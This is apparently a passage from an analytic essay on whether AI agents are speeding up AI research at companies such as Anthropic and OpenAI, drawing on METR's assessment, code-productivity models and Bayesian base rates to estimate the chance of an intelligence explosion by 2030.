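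Two human researchers recovered 23% of the gap in about a week, while the agents recovered 97%. The agents came up with their own hypotheses, ran the experiments and shared their findings with one another. They ran for a combined 800 hours, perhaps ten times as long as the two people worked, but the computing cost only about $18,000. People had chosen the problem and written the scoring rules. The winning method also didn't transfer cleanly to full-sized models, which weakens the result considerably, because agents that can try hundreds of variations may find one that suits the test setup and little else.

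Agents do even better when the task is narrower. Anthropic gives each new model the code for training a small AI model and asks it to make the code run as fast as possible. Claude Opus 4 made the code about three times faster in May 2025, and Claude Mythos Preview made it about 52 times faster in April 2026. A skilled person needs four to eight hours to make it four times faster. The size of the gain depends on how inefficient the starting code is, so it doesn't predict how much agents could speed up real training runs.

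The other project is the experiment with unpublished papers that Salvaggio used as evidence against self-improvement. Peter Kirgis, Andrew Schwartz, Stephan Rabanser and colleagues ran it in July 2026, and AI as Normal Technology's *AI agents can't yet do open-ended AI research* describes it. The researchers call the method a shadow evaluation because the agent shadows a study people have already done. The agents had six days and thousands of dollars' worth of model use and computing power to answer the main questions of two papers. Because the papers were unpublished, the agents couldn't look up the answers. The original authors then reviewed the agents' papers and rejected both.

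The team spent over a hundred hours reading the agents' logs to find out why. The reviewers found some of the proposed directions impressive, so a lack of ideas was not the main problem. But the agents abandoned those directions after testing them on poor or made-up data. They gave up their most ambitious goals within a day and never fundamentally changed course. Their own AI reviewers pointed out many of the faults that the human reviewers later found, and the agents responded by adding caveats to the papers. Both agents finished with more than half of their budget for model use unspent.

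Two papers are a very small sample. The reviewers also knew that AI had written the papers, and may have preferred the approach they had taken themselves. Some of the failures, such as leaving money unspent and ignoring length limits, look like ones that companies could train away fairly quickly.

The agents in Anthropic's experiment could make bad decisions too, but they could see this from the score within hours and try another idea. In the shadow evaluation, the agents had to work out for themselves whether an experiment had failed because the idea was wrong or because the test was poor. Anthropic's researchers had done much of that thinking when they designed the score. A large part of open-ended research is finding a measurement worth improving, and there is little evidence yet that agents can do this well.

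More recent tests had similar results. On 20 November, METR published an update by Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026), *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly and are getting harder to measure*. Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026) reports that METR asked models to design new AI evaluations, and its staff found none of them useful. The models also did worse than people at grading philosophical arguments, though they kept improving exponentially on work that a machine can check. Hong (2026), in *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, tried six models on actual work from Epoch AI. None of them, including the two with the highest ECI scores, met the standard Epoch expects of an employee.

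### Are real tasks much shorter than the benchmarks suggest?

Naam, in *The Real World vs the Graphs*, gives newer figures to support his argument that time horizons greatly exaggerate what AI can do in real research. By his count, AI succeeds 80% of the time only on tasks of about nine minutes at Google and 16 minutes at OpenAI. Estimates based on benchmark scores are 41 and 33 times longer. He also claims the gap is growing, because OpenAI's real-world figure rose far more slowly from June to October than the charts predict.

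The two measurements use minutes differently. *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* uses times from people with relevant expertise, but someone who works on a particular system every day can be much faster. Naam says this difference could be as much as tenfold, which would account for most of the gap. Also, OpenAI's task lengths are estimates, because nobody was timed doing the tasks by hand.

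The gap also depends on the success rate. OpenAI's published figures allow a rough check. Suppose that success falls along an S-shaped curve as tasks get longer, the type of curve METR uses, and place each group of tasks at the middle of its range. The figures for March and October then imply these time horizons:

| Success rate | March 2026 | October 2026 | Doubling time |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | about 50 minutes | about 2¼ hours | about 5 months |
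| 80% | about 13 minutes | about 16 minutes | about 19 months |

At 80%, this agrees with Naam on both the length and the slow growth. At 50%, growth is only a little slower than the four-month doubling on the benchmarks. The 80% row is less reliable, because it extrapolates the curve from tasks of several hours down to tasks of a few minutes. But the faster growth on longer tasks doesn't depend on the curve. In October, agents succeeded more often on four-to-eight-hour tasks (35%) than they had in March on tasks half as long (23%).

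Growth at the 80% success rate may be slow partly because some requests fail regardless of length, due to ambiguous instructions or broken tools. If 15% of requests are impossible, an agent must succeed at 94% of the rest to reach 80% overall, but at only 59% of the rest to reach 50%. Naam adjusts his OpenAI figure for this and says it makes little difference to his conclusions. But the right adjustment is hard to know, and results at high success rates are very sensitive to it.

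Naam is therefore right that time horizons exaggerate what agents can do in real work. Even at 50% success, the time horizon of at least 16 hours that METR measured for Claude Mythos Preview is about seven times as long as OpenAI's agents managed in real work half a year later. METR's own results on judgement also support him. His claim that the gap is growing holds at 80% success but looks much weaker at 50%. Whether the gap is growing matters more for the probability of an explosion than how large it is, because if time horizons double every five months, a constant sevenfold gap is a delay of 14 months.

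If the 50% trend continued, agents would succeed at half of all month-long research tasks by about mid-2029, between the two deadlines used here. On the 80% trend, they wouldn't succeed at 80% of tasks that take even a full working day until the 2030s.

Which trend is more useful depends on how easily someone can check the work. If an automatic test can recognise a good answer, a company can run four agents on a task that each agent has a 46% chance of completing. At least one would succeed about 91% of the time, or less often if they tend to fail for the same reasons. The 50% trend is then a fair guide. Without such a test, a researcher has to read all four answers and may pick the wrong one, so the 80% trend is a better guide for work like deciding what an experiment has shown.

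## Judging whether AI progress has sped up because of AI

If agents now do a useful share of AI research, better models should arrive sooner. To test this, we need to know whether progress has sped up and whether AI is the cause. A company that buys twice as many chips, or has one very good idea, will improve its models faster even if nobody there uses an agent. And if agents make a team 30% more productive in a year when ideas become 30% harder to find, the pace will stay the same even though the agents are helping.

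Most of the public evidence comes from METR's assessment of Anthropic, published on 5 November 2026.

### Eleven weeks inside Anthropic

METR's staff did the work between 12 August and 29 October. Zvi Mowshowitz quotes their account of it in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*. They saw benchmark scores for unreleased models, the computing power used for each kind of training, past gains in algorithmic efficiency, staff numbers, internal surveys and spending on agents. They also interviewed about 15 key employees. In exchange, Anthropic could redact anything that was not already public, and METR could say whether its conclusions depended on the redactions.

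METR found that the scores of Anthropic's models on the AECI, the company's version of the Epoch index, have risen 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as they did before (95% confidence interval 1.5 to 2.8). Drawing also on the redacted evidence, METR judges overall that Anthropic now improves its models about twice as fast as it did between March 2024 and October 2025. METR would not be surprised if the true figure were 1.3 or 3 times.

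METR is confident that faster growth in training compute does not explain the speed-up. According to Luisa Rodriguez, who hosts a podcast for the careers organisation 80,000 Hours, METR thinks Anthropic's use of AI in research probably accounts for most of today's acceleration, with a best guess of about 80%. Anthropic's staff told METR that AI speeds up research mainly by assisting people, though METR saw signs that fully autonomous contributions would soon matter more.

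METR also looked for shortages of computing power, data or new algorithms that could slow progress over the next 12 months and found no significant ones. It is not confident in this finding, because its view of the bottlenecks changed several times as it got more information.

Most, but not all, of the METR staff who worked on the project reported the doubling, according to uncutnews.ch's *Die Entwicklung der KI schreitet immer schneller voran*, which reprints METR's summary in German. METR had thought a marked speed-up would be surprising, because ideas get harder to find and progress depends heavily on growth in computing power. Their report deserves a little extra trust because it contradicts what they expected, but it can't replace evidence that others can check.

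### How firm is the doubling?

METR repeated its analysis of the index using other statistical methods, using different benchmarks and leaving out some models. Rodriguez reports that almost every version still gave about double the pace. These checks make it less likely that the result depends on the choice of method, but every version used the scores of one company's models over about a year.

Toby Ord has raised the most specific objection to the speed-up figure of 1.9. Claude Mythos Preview came from a much larger training run than its predecessors, and a run like that usually brings a one-off jump in ability. After allowing for that jump, Ord gets a speed-up of about 1.4.

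A rough check gives a similar answer. Anthropic is gaining about 26 points a year, 1.9 times its old pace of 13.6. Mythos Preview beat the old trend by 5.8 points. If we treat all of that as a one-off gain, about 20 points a year remain, or roughly 1.5 times the old pace.

Ord's argument is compatible with METR's finding about computing power. Suppose a company's computing power triples every year, but for two years it can't make good use of very large models. When it learns how, it benefits from the accumulated growth all at once, so the scores jump even though computing power never grew any faster.

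Telling a one-off jump from a steeper trend requires scores from later models. After a one-off jump, scores climb at the old rate from a higher level, but on a steeper trend they keep pulling away from the old line. Mowshowitz says that someone who looks only at Anthropic's public models could still argue for a single jump at Mythos and no other change. The evidence against this comes from three unreleased models, which finished training between July and October 2026 and which no one outside the company can test. They raise the estimated speed-up only from about 1.7 to 1.9, but they are the best evidence that progress stayed fast after the jump.

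They could also make the line look too steep if METR dated them differently from older models. If it dated older models by their release and these three by the end of training, two months before release, twelve months of progress would appear to have taken ten. That alone would make progress look 1.2 times as fast.

METR warns that the earlier pace may have been unusually slow, which would exaggerate the speed-up. If the company's normal pace were 16 points a year, 26 points a year would be a speed-up of 1.6 times instead of 1.9.

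METR's conclusion covers only well-specified tasks, where it is clear what counts as success. Naam points out that Anthropic has not released data on real work as detailed as OpenAI's, so outsiders can't tell whether Anthropic's agents have improved as quickly at less clearly specified tasks. The index can also miss real progress. METR notes that AI's scores on mathematics benchmarks have not started rising much faster, although AI has recently helped solve problems that mathematicians had been unable to solve for decades.

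The AI safety researcher Buck Shlegeris replies to people who rely on Ord's figure that the test scores were just the only part of METR's analysis that Anthropic left unredacted, not METR's main reason for its conclusion. METR says the redacted evidence made it take the doubling more seriously. This is a fair reply, but readers have to trust METR about evidence they can't see. The public evidence best supports a speed-up at Anthropic of roughly 1.4 to 2 times, and METR's judgement is a reason to favour the upper half of that range.

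### Why OpenAI's trend looks flatter

OpenAI's figures don't show a doubling. Leading models have gained 16.4 points a year since August 2025 on OpenAI's internal version of the Epoch index, according to *ИИ-агенты OpenAI уже самостоятельно выполняют 46% коротких исследовательских задач*. Epoch AI estimates a gain of 14 points a year since late 2024. Both are far below Anthropic's pace of about 26.

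The increase from 14 to 16.4 points a year is only 17%, but it understates any speed-up because the two periods overlap. Suppose both figures described one series running from December 2024 to October 2026. If the gain averaged 14 points a year overall and 16.4 over the last 14 months, it would have averaged only about 10 over the first eight, making the recent pace 1.7 times the earlier one. This ratio isn't a reliable estimate, because the figures come from different versions of the index and a trend line is not a simple average. But OpenAI's number doesn't rule out a considerable acceleration.

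Differences between the indices could explain some of the gap between the companies. Epoch AI's method estimates the difficulty of each benchmark and the ability of each model together, so it can compare models tested on different benchmarks. Mowshowitz's *Claude Mythos #3* quotes Anthropic saying that its version adds benchmarks that are not public. A point on one company's index may therefore represent a larger improvement than a point on the other's. Comparing each company with its own past avoids this problem, but the figure of 14 points a year describes the whole field, not OpenAI's earlier pace.

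A larger part probably comes from Anthropic catching up. Naam converted Anthropic's scores to Epoch's scale in spring 2026 and found that Mythos Preview departed from Anthropic's own trend but not from the industry's. Mythos took Anthropic from well behind OpenAI to narrowly ahead. Gary Marcus uses the same comparison in *Misplaced panic over AI progress* to argue that Mythos was not far off trend.

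Ryan Greenblatt, another AI safety researcher, disputes that Naam's comparison is meaningful. Mowshowitz thinks it is meaningful, but that comparing a new Claude model with earlier ones is a better test. He argues that if Claude models have always scored below their real ability on this index, a new one probably does too, so a sudden rise in its score reflects a real gain.

Anthropic would have to have done a lot of catching up for that to explain the whole difference. It improved by 26 points a year and OpenAI by 16.4, so Anthropic gained nearly 10 points on OpenAI in a year, or about seven months of progress at OpenAI's pace. Part of this gain may not be real if OpenAI's figure leaves out unreleased models and Anthropic's includes them.

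METR also found that Anthropic's speed-up looks smaller when compared with other companies' models than with its own earlier ones. METR suggests that Anthropic may have been catching up, or that rivals may have tuned their models more closely to the tests. According to Rodriguez, Tadepalli used public data to check the catch-up explanation, expecting to cast doubt on METR's result, but was convinced by it.

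The two companies may also differ. Anthropic's agents might help its researchers more, or its researchers might have had a better year. OpenAI could show which explanation is right by publishing its scores on the same index from before August 2025, including those of unreleased models.

AI-driven acceleration, as defined earlier, requires the best model from any company to gain about 27 points in a year. If Anthropic spent part of the past year catching up, the best model gained less than Anthropic did, probably between 16 and 26 points. The AI industry has therefore probably not met this requirement yet, although Anthropic, its new leader, may now be improving at nearly the required rate. A company that is already in front has no one to catch up with, so another year at 26 points would be much harder to dismiss as evidence of acceleration.

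### How much of the speed-up AI caused

METR's 80% is AI's share of the extra speed. If Anthropic's pace has gone from 1 to 2, AI adds 0.8, and the pace without it would be 1.2. If the true speed-up is Ord's 1.4, AI adds only 0.32 at the same share.

The estimate also applies only to October 2026, not to the whole preceding year. METR thinks causes other than AI played a large part when the acceleration began in late 2025. In a passage that Mowshowitz quotes, Anthropic likewise attributes the gains it could identify in Mythos Preview to human research. The people involved told Anthropic in interviews that the AI models of the time had given them no significant help. So people seem to have produced much of the jump that makes the line so steep, and the case for AI as the main cause depends on what happened later.

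Some of the evidence for that case is public. One researcher told METR that Anthropic was finding promising directions because "people can spam 10 ideas at Claude and just see what sticks." The speed-up also began around the time Claude became able to write code by itself for hours. But this timing is weak evidence, because Anthropic's account of Mythos suggests that something else was speeding up the company's progress in those months.

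According to Rodriguez, METR also argues that a hiring spree, a new source of data or a research breakthrough may have started the speed-up but can't explain why it has lasted. This argument would be persuasive if the speed-up had lasted three or four years, but after only one year, two or three good human ideas in a row could still explain it.

AI progress recently sped up for a different reason. *METR Time Horizons*, an online post about METR's January 2026 figures, notes that time horizons had begun to grow about tenfold a year, compared with threefold before 2024. The post attributes this to companies rapidly increasing their spending on reinforcement learning, in which a model learns from the results of its own attempts. It predicted that growth would slow again in 2026 or 2027, once reinforcement learning used a sizeable share of computing power. METR saw how much computing power Anthropic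 put into each kind of training, so it could probably have spotted a shift like this. Outsiders can't repeat the check because Anthropic redacted the details.

Anthropic's redactions affect the 80% figure more than any other in the assessment. METR says that much of the redacted evidence has several plausible interpretations, and that its own researchers and Anthropic's are very unsure how to combine it. The public therefore has to rely on METR's judgement more than METR would like.

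Sam McCandlish, a co-founder of Anthropic, accepted that the redactions make METR's work harder to check. In a statement printed in ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026), he said the redacted details are commercially sensitive and could show rivals how to go faster. He agreed with many of METR's conclusions but thought it hard to say exactly how much AI speeds up the research. He promised Anthropic would publish its own analysis of its pace in the coming weeks.

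McCandlish's argument is reasonable for technical details but less convincing for summary numbers, such as staff estimates of how much of the progress in each research area is due to AI. Those numbers would be of little use to a competitor.

Another reason for caution is that METR may not be fully independent of the companies it evaluates. NDTV's *Anthropic Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* reports that METR is funded by donations and takes no payment for its evaluations, but AI companies give it access to their models and free use of them. METR therefore has a motive to avoid offending these companies if it wants to keep working with them. In this case, though, its finding was awkward for Anthropic. Benzinga's *Anthropic Raises AI Risk Concerns* (2026) reports that Anthropic said in August that AI made its research significantly faster, but not yet twice as fast. METR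 calculated a speedup of 1.97 times from Anthropic's private data. Anthropic has since said in its share prospectus that it has crossed the threshold it had set for itself.

A more serious problem is that Anthropic supplied the data. METR worked mainly with two of the company's researchers, and its conclusions depend on what those researchers thought to show METR. This matters even if they didn't intend to mislead anyone, because people who believe that AI is speeding up their work will naturally collect evidence of it.

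AI likely caused at least half of Anthropic's speed-up by October 2026, but this is much less certain than the speed-up itself.

### What eight times as much code implies

Companies can measure the use of agents far more easily than the pace of research. OpenAI separates the inputs to research, such as agents and computing power, from its outputs, which are better models. Its inputs have grown sharply. The Free Press Journal's *OpenAI Says Its Team Relies on AI Coding Agents* reports that by August, agents were producing 124 times as much output for the typical research employee as they had in December. But OpenAI's index does not show anything close to a hundredfold change in the pace of progress.

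Kwa (2026), a METR researcher writing for himself, worked out what Anthropic's eightfold rise in merged code per person since 2021-24 might imply for research. Kwa's simplest model treats research as a combination of code and everything else researchers do, such as thinking, writing and interpreting results:

research output = code^β × other work^(1−β)

Here β (unrelated to the β in the standard growth model) is the share of their time that researchers spent on coding before AI. Kwa sets it at a half. If the amount of code rises eightfold and other work stays the same, output rises by a factor of 8^0.5, or about 2.8.

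Kwa finds that the answer hardly changes if code and other work are stronger complements or closer substitutes than the formula assumes. If they are strong complements, researchers would shift time from coding to the other work. To produce eight times as much code, they would then have to write about 23 times as much per hour, and their output would still rise 2.75-fold. If they are close substitutes, researchers would spend nearly all their time coding, at only about four times the old speed, and output would rise 3.07-fold.

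The result depends much more on β, as Kwa acknowledges. Writing eight times as much code makes researchers only 1.9 times as productive if they used to spend 30% of their time coding, and 4.3 times as productive if they used to spend 70%.

Even a correct estimate of the gain in researchers' productivity would overstate how much research speeds up, because experiments also need chips. Kwa uses Greenblatt's suggestion that, when computing power is fixed, the pace of research is proportional to researcher output raised to the power of 0.55. On that assumption, researchers would have to become 3.5 times as productive to double the pace, and the 2.8-fold productivity gain from the simple model would speed research up by a factor of 1.77.

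Kwa also gives the increase in code for two earlier quarters. Putting all three through the same formulas gives the following multiples of the position without AI:

| Period | Code per person | Researcher output | Pace of research |
|---|---|---|---|
| Last quarter of 2025 | 2.5 | 1.6 | 1.3 |
| First quarter of 2026 | 5.8 | 2.4 | 1.6 |
| Second quarter of 2026 | 8 | 2.8 | 1.8 |

These figures fit METR's account quite well. When the index turned upwards in late 2025, coding agents were probably adding too little to double the pace, consistent with METR's view that other causes were important then. By mid-2026, AI was contributing enough to account for most of a doubling. But METR compares today's pace with that of 2024-25, when AI was already helping somewhat, so the 1.8 is not an independent estimate of METR's number.

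The table also assumes that a line of code is worth as much as it used to be. In a METR trial in early 2025, developers wrote between 1.2 and 2.6 times as many lines for a task when they could use AI. Kwa's rough central figure is that Anthropic's code is now 1.83 times as long for the same function. If so, eight times as much code provides only about 4.4 times as much functionality. In a version of the model where AI helps less with the most important code, researchers would then be 1.8 to 2.1 times as productive.

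People also use AI to write code they would never have bothered to write by hand. Kwa's examples from METR include redoing all of a project's statistics for a single check. If Anthropic's new code is 1.5 times as long as it needs to be and half of it is nearly worthless, the eightfold rise in code shrinks to 2.7-fold, the rise in researcher output to 1.6-fold, and the speed-up in research to 1.3-fold.

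Kwa's central estimate is that coding agents make Anthropic's researchers about 2.5 times as productive, which would make research about 1.7 times as fast. He notes that others at METR disagree with his assumptions and that only Claude has checked his mathematics. His calculation shows that the code figures are compatible with a substantial speed-up, but it can't show that one has happened. Anthropic has the data to count useful code accurately, which would improve the estimate.

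### Twelve times as productive?

Anthropic employees who use its most capable internal model say they are, on average, about 12 times as productive as they would be without AI. The Indian Express reports that METR got this figure from informal Slack polls and interviews, and that it was about half as large a few months earlier, when staff were using Claude Mythos 5.

If every researcher were 12 times as productive, research would be almost four times as fast, according to Greenblatt's formula. METR estimates that the pace is about half that. Either the formula is wrong, or the employees are describing something other than their contribution to progress.

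A few very high answers can make an average misleading. If nine people report a threefold gain and a tenth reports 93-fold, the mean is 12. *wunan's shortform* quotes earlier results from Anthropic in which heavy users of AI reported a median gain of twofold but a mean of more than threefold. People may also base their estimates on the tasks that AI does best. Building a tool in an hour instead of two weeks saves someone that much time only if they would otherwise have spent the two weeks building it.

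In May, METR (2026) criticised Anthropic's use of a staff survey in an earlier risk report. It objected to the small sample, the framing and the lack of detail in the questions, and thought the results gave little evidence about risk. In November, it described the new answers as consistent with a doubling of the pace but hard to interpret.

METR's doubts about such surveys come partly from its own experiment. In early 2025, it recruited 16 experienced developers who had worked for years on large open-source projects. They listed real tasks, such as fixing bugs and adding features, and METR randomly decided for each task whether they could use AI. Most of them used the coding tool Cursor Pro with Claude 3.5 or 3.7 Sonnet. IBM's *本当にAIでコーディングが速くなりますか?* reports that the developers expected AI to make them 24% faster and afterwards believed it had made them 20% faster, but tasks took 19% longer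 when they could use AI.

Quentin Anthony, a participant, thought he and others kept asking the AI to solve a whole problem at once because it was more fun than working through it. Nate Rush, a METR researcher, said the study did not explain why the developers misjudged their speed. He also stressed that it measured only time, which is one part of productivity.

The trial is now mainly of historical interest, because the models are far out of date and the developers knew their projects so well that AI could add little. Kwa reports that when METR later wanted to measure the effect again, it could not run a randomised trial because developers were too reluctant to work without AI. That suggests they found AI more useful than before, though the participants in 2025 also thought it was helping. METR's later survey of technical workers relied on self-reported productivity, with no timed comparison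 to check it against.

The developers in 2025 overestimated their speed by a factor of roughly 1.4. Correcting the twelvefold claim by the same factor would reduce it only to about 8, so most of the difference between 12 and METR's estimate must have other causes, such as counting work that matters little to the next model.

The change between the two polls may be more informative than either number, because a bias that affects both equally cancels out. Self-reported productivity doubled in a few months. If it took four months, and Anthropic's models were improving at 26 AECI points a year, productivity rose by about 8% per point. This is close to the 9% per point from Anthropic's earlier survey, but below the roughly 15% required for the feedback loop to sustain itself if r is 1. At the same pace of model improvement, productivity would have to double in about ten weeks to reach 15%.

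## Setting a starting probability

How much the speed-up at Anthropic should change someone's estimate depends on the estimate they started with. A reader who gave an intelligence explosion by 2030 a one-in-a-million chance and a reader who gave it a one-in-three chance could agree about every figure METR published and still end up far apart. A starting probability, or prior, is the probability a person would give before taking the evidence into account. This section bases its prior only on the long record of AI research and of other technologies. It leaves out what agents could do in 2026, because that evidence would otherwise be counted twice.

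### What a probability means for something that has never happened

The probabilities here have to measure personal confidence, because the years to 2030 will happen only once. A coin can be tossed many times, so a probability of 50% can describe how often it lands heads. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Imprecise Probabilities* (2014) gives a standard way to measure confidence, which goes back to Frank Ramsey and Bruno de Finetti. Here, the method would use a ticket that pays $1 if an intelligence explosion happens and nothing otherwise. If you would be equally willing to buy or sell the ticket for 20 cents, your probability is 20%.

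You can estimate your probability by imagining a bag of 100 balls, some of them red, and asking whether drawing a red ball is more or less likely than the explosion. If the two seem equally likely with 20 red balls in the bag, your probability is 20%. A real bet would work badly because nobody knows what a dollar would be worth after an explosion.

Personal probabilities also have to be consistent with one another, which philosophers call coherence. Suppose someone gives 30% to an explosion by the end of 2030 but only 20% to AI-driven acceleration, although any explosion would also be an acceleration. A bookmaker can sell them a ticket for 30 cents that pays $1 if an explosion happens, and buy from them a ticket for 20 cents that pays $1 if an acceleration happens. They are then 10 cents down and can't win it back. If an explosion happens, they collect $1 and pay $1. If only an acceleration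 happens, they pay $1 and collect nothing. If neither happens, neither ticket pays.

A set of bets like this is a Dutch book. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Dutch Book Arguments*, anyone whose betting prices break the rules of probability is open to one, and anyone whose prices obey the rules is not, provided the kinds of bet are suitably restricted. A Dutch book shows that a person's prices contradict one another, but not that the person will lose money, because people can refuse to bet.

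Coherent probabilities can still be badly wrong. A forecaster is well calibrated if, for example, the things they call 20% likely happen about 20% of the time, and you need many forecasts to check this. The Brier rule scores each forecast by squaring the difference between the probability and the outcome, which is 1 if the event happened and 0 if it didn't. Lower scores are better. If there is no intelligence explosion, a 20% forecast scores 0.04 and a 5% forecast scores 0.0025. If there is one, they score 0.64 and about 0.90.

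Under this rule, forecasters get their best (lowest) expected score by reporting the probability they believe. Someone who believes 20% and reports it has an expected score of 0.8 × 0.04 + 0.2 × 0.64 = 0.16. Reporting 5% would raise the expected score to 0.18, and reporting 50% would raise it to 0.25.

### How evidence changes the number

Bayes's rule gives the coherent way to change a probability when new evidence arrives. It is simplest in terms of odds, which compare the probability that a claim is true with the probability that it is false:

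odds afterwards = odds before × likelihood ratio

The likelihood ratio is how many times more probable the observation is if the claim is true than if it is false. A probability of 5% means odds of 1 to 19. An observation with a likelihood ratio of 4 raises the odds to 4 to 19, or about 17%. After the same observation, the reader who began at one in three would be at 67%, and the reader who began at one in a million would be at four in a million.

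An observation that is equally probable whether or not an intelligence explosion is starting has a likelihood ratio of 1 and should not change the probability. The fast adoption of agents by businesses has a ratio close to 1. Two ratios can be multiplied only if the second observation adds information to the first, so ten news articles about METR's assessment count as one piece of evidence.

### Seventy years without success

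Researchers usually date the field of AI to a workshop at Dartmouth College in 1956. Seventy years of work have not produced full automation of AI research. The mathematician Pierre-Simon Laplace devised a rule for cases like this, where the only information is how often something has been tried and how often it has worked. The rule assumes that each trial has the same unknown chance of success and, before the first trial, treats every chance from 0 to 100% as equally likely. After n failures and no successes, the probability that the next trial succeeds is 1/(n+2).

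If each year counts as one trial, the probability of full automation in the next year is 1/72, or 1.4%. The probability that it doesn't happen in any of the next four years is 71/72 × 72/73 × 73/74 × 74/75, which simplifies to 71/75. The probability of full automation by the end of 2030 is therefore about 5%.

But a year is an odd unit for a trial, because a year of AI research in 1960 involved a few people and very slow machines, while a year now involves far more researchers, chips and agents. We could instead define a trial as a fixed amount of research effort, and assume that the next four years will contain as much effort as all previous years combined. If the n trials so far have all failed and n is large, the probability that the next n also fail is (n+1)/(2n+1), or just over a half. The probability of at least one success is therefore just under 50%, compared with 5% when each trial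 was a year.

Total effort would double in four years if it grew by only 19% a year. The table shows the result for other growth rates. The 11% rate is roughly how fast the number of peer-reviewed AI papers grew in the two decades to 2019, and the threefold rate is the recent growth in research staff and chips from the earlier calculation of r.

| What counts as a trial | Probability of success by the end of 2030 |
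|---|---|
| A calendar year | 5% |
| A unit of effort, if total effort grows 11% a year | 34% |
| A unit of effort, if total effort grows 19% a year | 50% |
| A unit of effort, if total effort grows threefold a year | 99% |

All four rows use the same rule and the same record of failure. Quoting only one of them as "the base rate" largely determines the answer in advance.

### Davidson's semi-informative priors

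Tom Davidson, whose later work for Forethought appears in earlier sections, tried to repair the rule in *Semi-informative priors over AI timelines* (2021), a report for the grant-maker Open Philanthropy. He forecast artificial general intelligence (AGI), which he defined as software that can do virtually any cognitive task as well as any human at no greater cost. That is somewhat harder to achieve than full automation of AI research.

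He imagines someone who went into isolation in 1956 and received only yearly updates on how much effort had gone into AI and whether AGI existed yet. Using Laplace's rule, this person would have started in 1956 with a 50% probability that AGI would arrive within a year and a 91% probability that it would arrive within ten. Treating each month as a trial, instead of each year, would have raised the ten-year figure to 99%. These probabilities are too high for the start of a hard research project. The rule is still too optimistic 70 years later because the failures since then have only partly corrected that starting point.

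Davidson's version has four inputs:

- The first-trial probability is the chance of success on the first attempt. Laplace's rule sets this at 50%.
- The number of virtual successes controls how fast repeated failure lowers the estimate. Davidson prefers a value between 0.5 and 1, and Laplace's rule uses 1.
- The start time is when failures begin to count, usually 1956.
- The trial definition is the unit of research, such as a year or a given percentage increase in total effort.

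After n failures, the probability of success within the next m trials is m/(N+n+m−1), assuming one virtual success and a first-trial probability of 1/N. With Laplace's N of 2, 70 failures and four years to go, this gives 4/75, or 5% as before.

The answer now depends mostly on N, which Davidson chooses by comparing AGI with other kinds of achievement. The right-hand column below shows the formula's results for 2027 to 2030 using his figures.

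| Compared with | First-trial probability | Success by the end of 2030 |
|---|---|---|
| Ambitious goals of established sciences, optimistic reading | 1/50 | 3.3% |
| The same, conservative reading | 1/300 | 1.1% |
| The same, lower limit | 1/3,000 | 0.1% |
| Technologies that scientists were trying to build in 2020 | below 1/100 | below 2.3% |
| Developments that transformed work and society | below 1/130 | below 2% |
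| Well-known mathematical conjectures | about 1/170 | 1.6% |

Davidson calls all of these arguments fairly weak. He finds the first comparison the most informative, but it relies on 11 scientific successes, which took a median of 75 years, and leaves out projects that failed. The comparison with conjectures has the best data, but conjectures have the least in common with AI. He settles on about 1/300.

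At that value, 70 years of failure lower the yearly chance only from 1/300 to 1/370. The long wait is therefore weak evidence that full automation is still far off. To put the chance of full automation by 2030 at one in a million from this record alone, someone would have to have believed in 1956 that it would probably take about four million years.

Davidson also counts effort in a less erratic way, treating each 1% increase in total researcher-years as one trial. Going from 100 researcher-years to 200 therefore counts the same as going from 1,000 to 2,000. He sets the first-trial probability so that, for a field growing at 4.3% a year, the long-run average for American research, this method gives the same probability as counting years. A faster-growing field goes through more trials each year.

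On this method, a year in which effort triples counts as about 26 ordinary years. If AI effort grew by 11% a year until now and triples every year until 2030, the past amounts to about 174 ordinary years and the next four years to about 104. The probability of full automation by the end of 2030 is then 18% with a first-trial probability of 1/300, 8% with 1/1,000 and 28% with 1/100. These figures go beyond Davidson's use of the method, because he counted people, while the threefold growth includes chips. But changing the unit now moves the answer from about 1% to 18%, a much smaller range than Laplace's 5% to 99%.

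Davidson's own estimate in 2021 was an 8% probability of AGI by 2036, with a plausible range of 1% to 18%. He gave equal weight to counting years, researcher-years and computing power, and a 10% weight to AGI being impossible. This estimate is now mostly of historical interest. In his cautious scenario, the largest training run would cost $100 million by 2036, but Anthropic alone spent 56 times as much on compute in one quarter of 2026, though not on a single run.

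A commenter on *Grokking "Semi-informative priors over AI timelines"*, Epoch AI's plain summary of the report, called the framework "useless" because AI research has no clear first trial from which to estimate the probability of success in later ones. Davidson agrees that a constant chance per trial is unrealistic. He compared his results with a model in which researchers have to complete several steps in order, and after a few decades the two agreed to within a factor of two. He compared only a few such models, but the agreement suggests that the choice of inputs matters more than the assumption of repeated trials.

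### Jumps in growth, tools that build tools, and false alarms

The world economy has shifted to much faster growth at least twice, first with farming and then with industry. The economist Robin Hanson used this pattern to argue that another jump is possible, after which the economy might double in weeks instead of years. Two jumps in roughly 10,000 years is an average of one per 5,000 years, which gives a probability of less than 0.1% for a jump in any four-year period.

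But technology changes much faster now than it did in the Bronze Age. Davidson also assumes two transformative developments, but makes the chance of another proportional to technological progress instead of time, and gets about 1/130 a year, or 3% over four years. Even that is an upper limit, because the next transformation might have nothing to do with AI.

Technologies that help to build their successors match the feedback loop more closely. They include computers, which engineers use to design chips; machine tools, which cut the parts for better machine tools; and compilers (programs that translate code into a form a machine can run), which translate the code of newer compilers. None of these made ten years of progress in one year as a result. If we count only these three, Laplace's rule gives the next such technology a 20% chance of doing so. If we divide the same history into 30 cases,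 the chance is about 3%.

These examples are evidence about what might happen after AI research is fully automated, but not about when that will happen. Because people still did most of the design work in them, the probability of an intelligence explosion after full automation should be higher than they suggest.

Some earlier predictions have also failed. Good thought it more probable than not that someone would build an ultraintelligent machine in the twentieth century. Vinge said in 1993 that he would be surprised if greater-than-human intelligence arrived before 2005 or after 2030, so his prediction could still come true in the next few years. Lowering the starting probability because of such mistakes would count the same evidence twice, since the 70 years of failure already include the fact that the machines didn't arrive.

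The mistakes do affect how much we should trust the next announcement. If enthusiasts declare in every decade that machine intelligence is close, a new declaration is almost as likely when it is far off as when it is close, so the declaration's likelihood ratio is barely above 1. This doesn't apply to measurements, because no one in 1965 could have reported that a machine was doing hours of AI research without help.

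### Are the numbers too poorly grounded to use?

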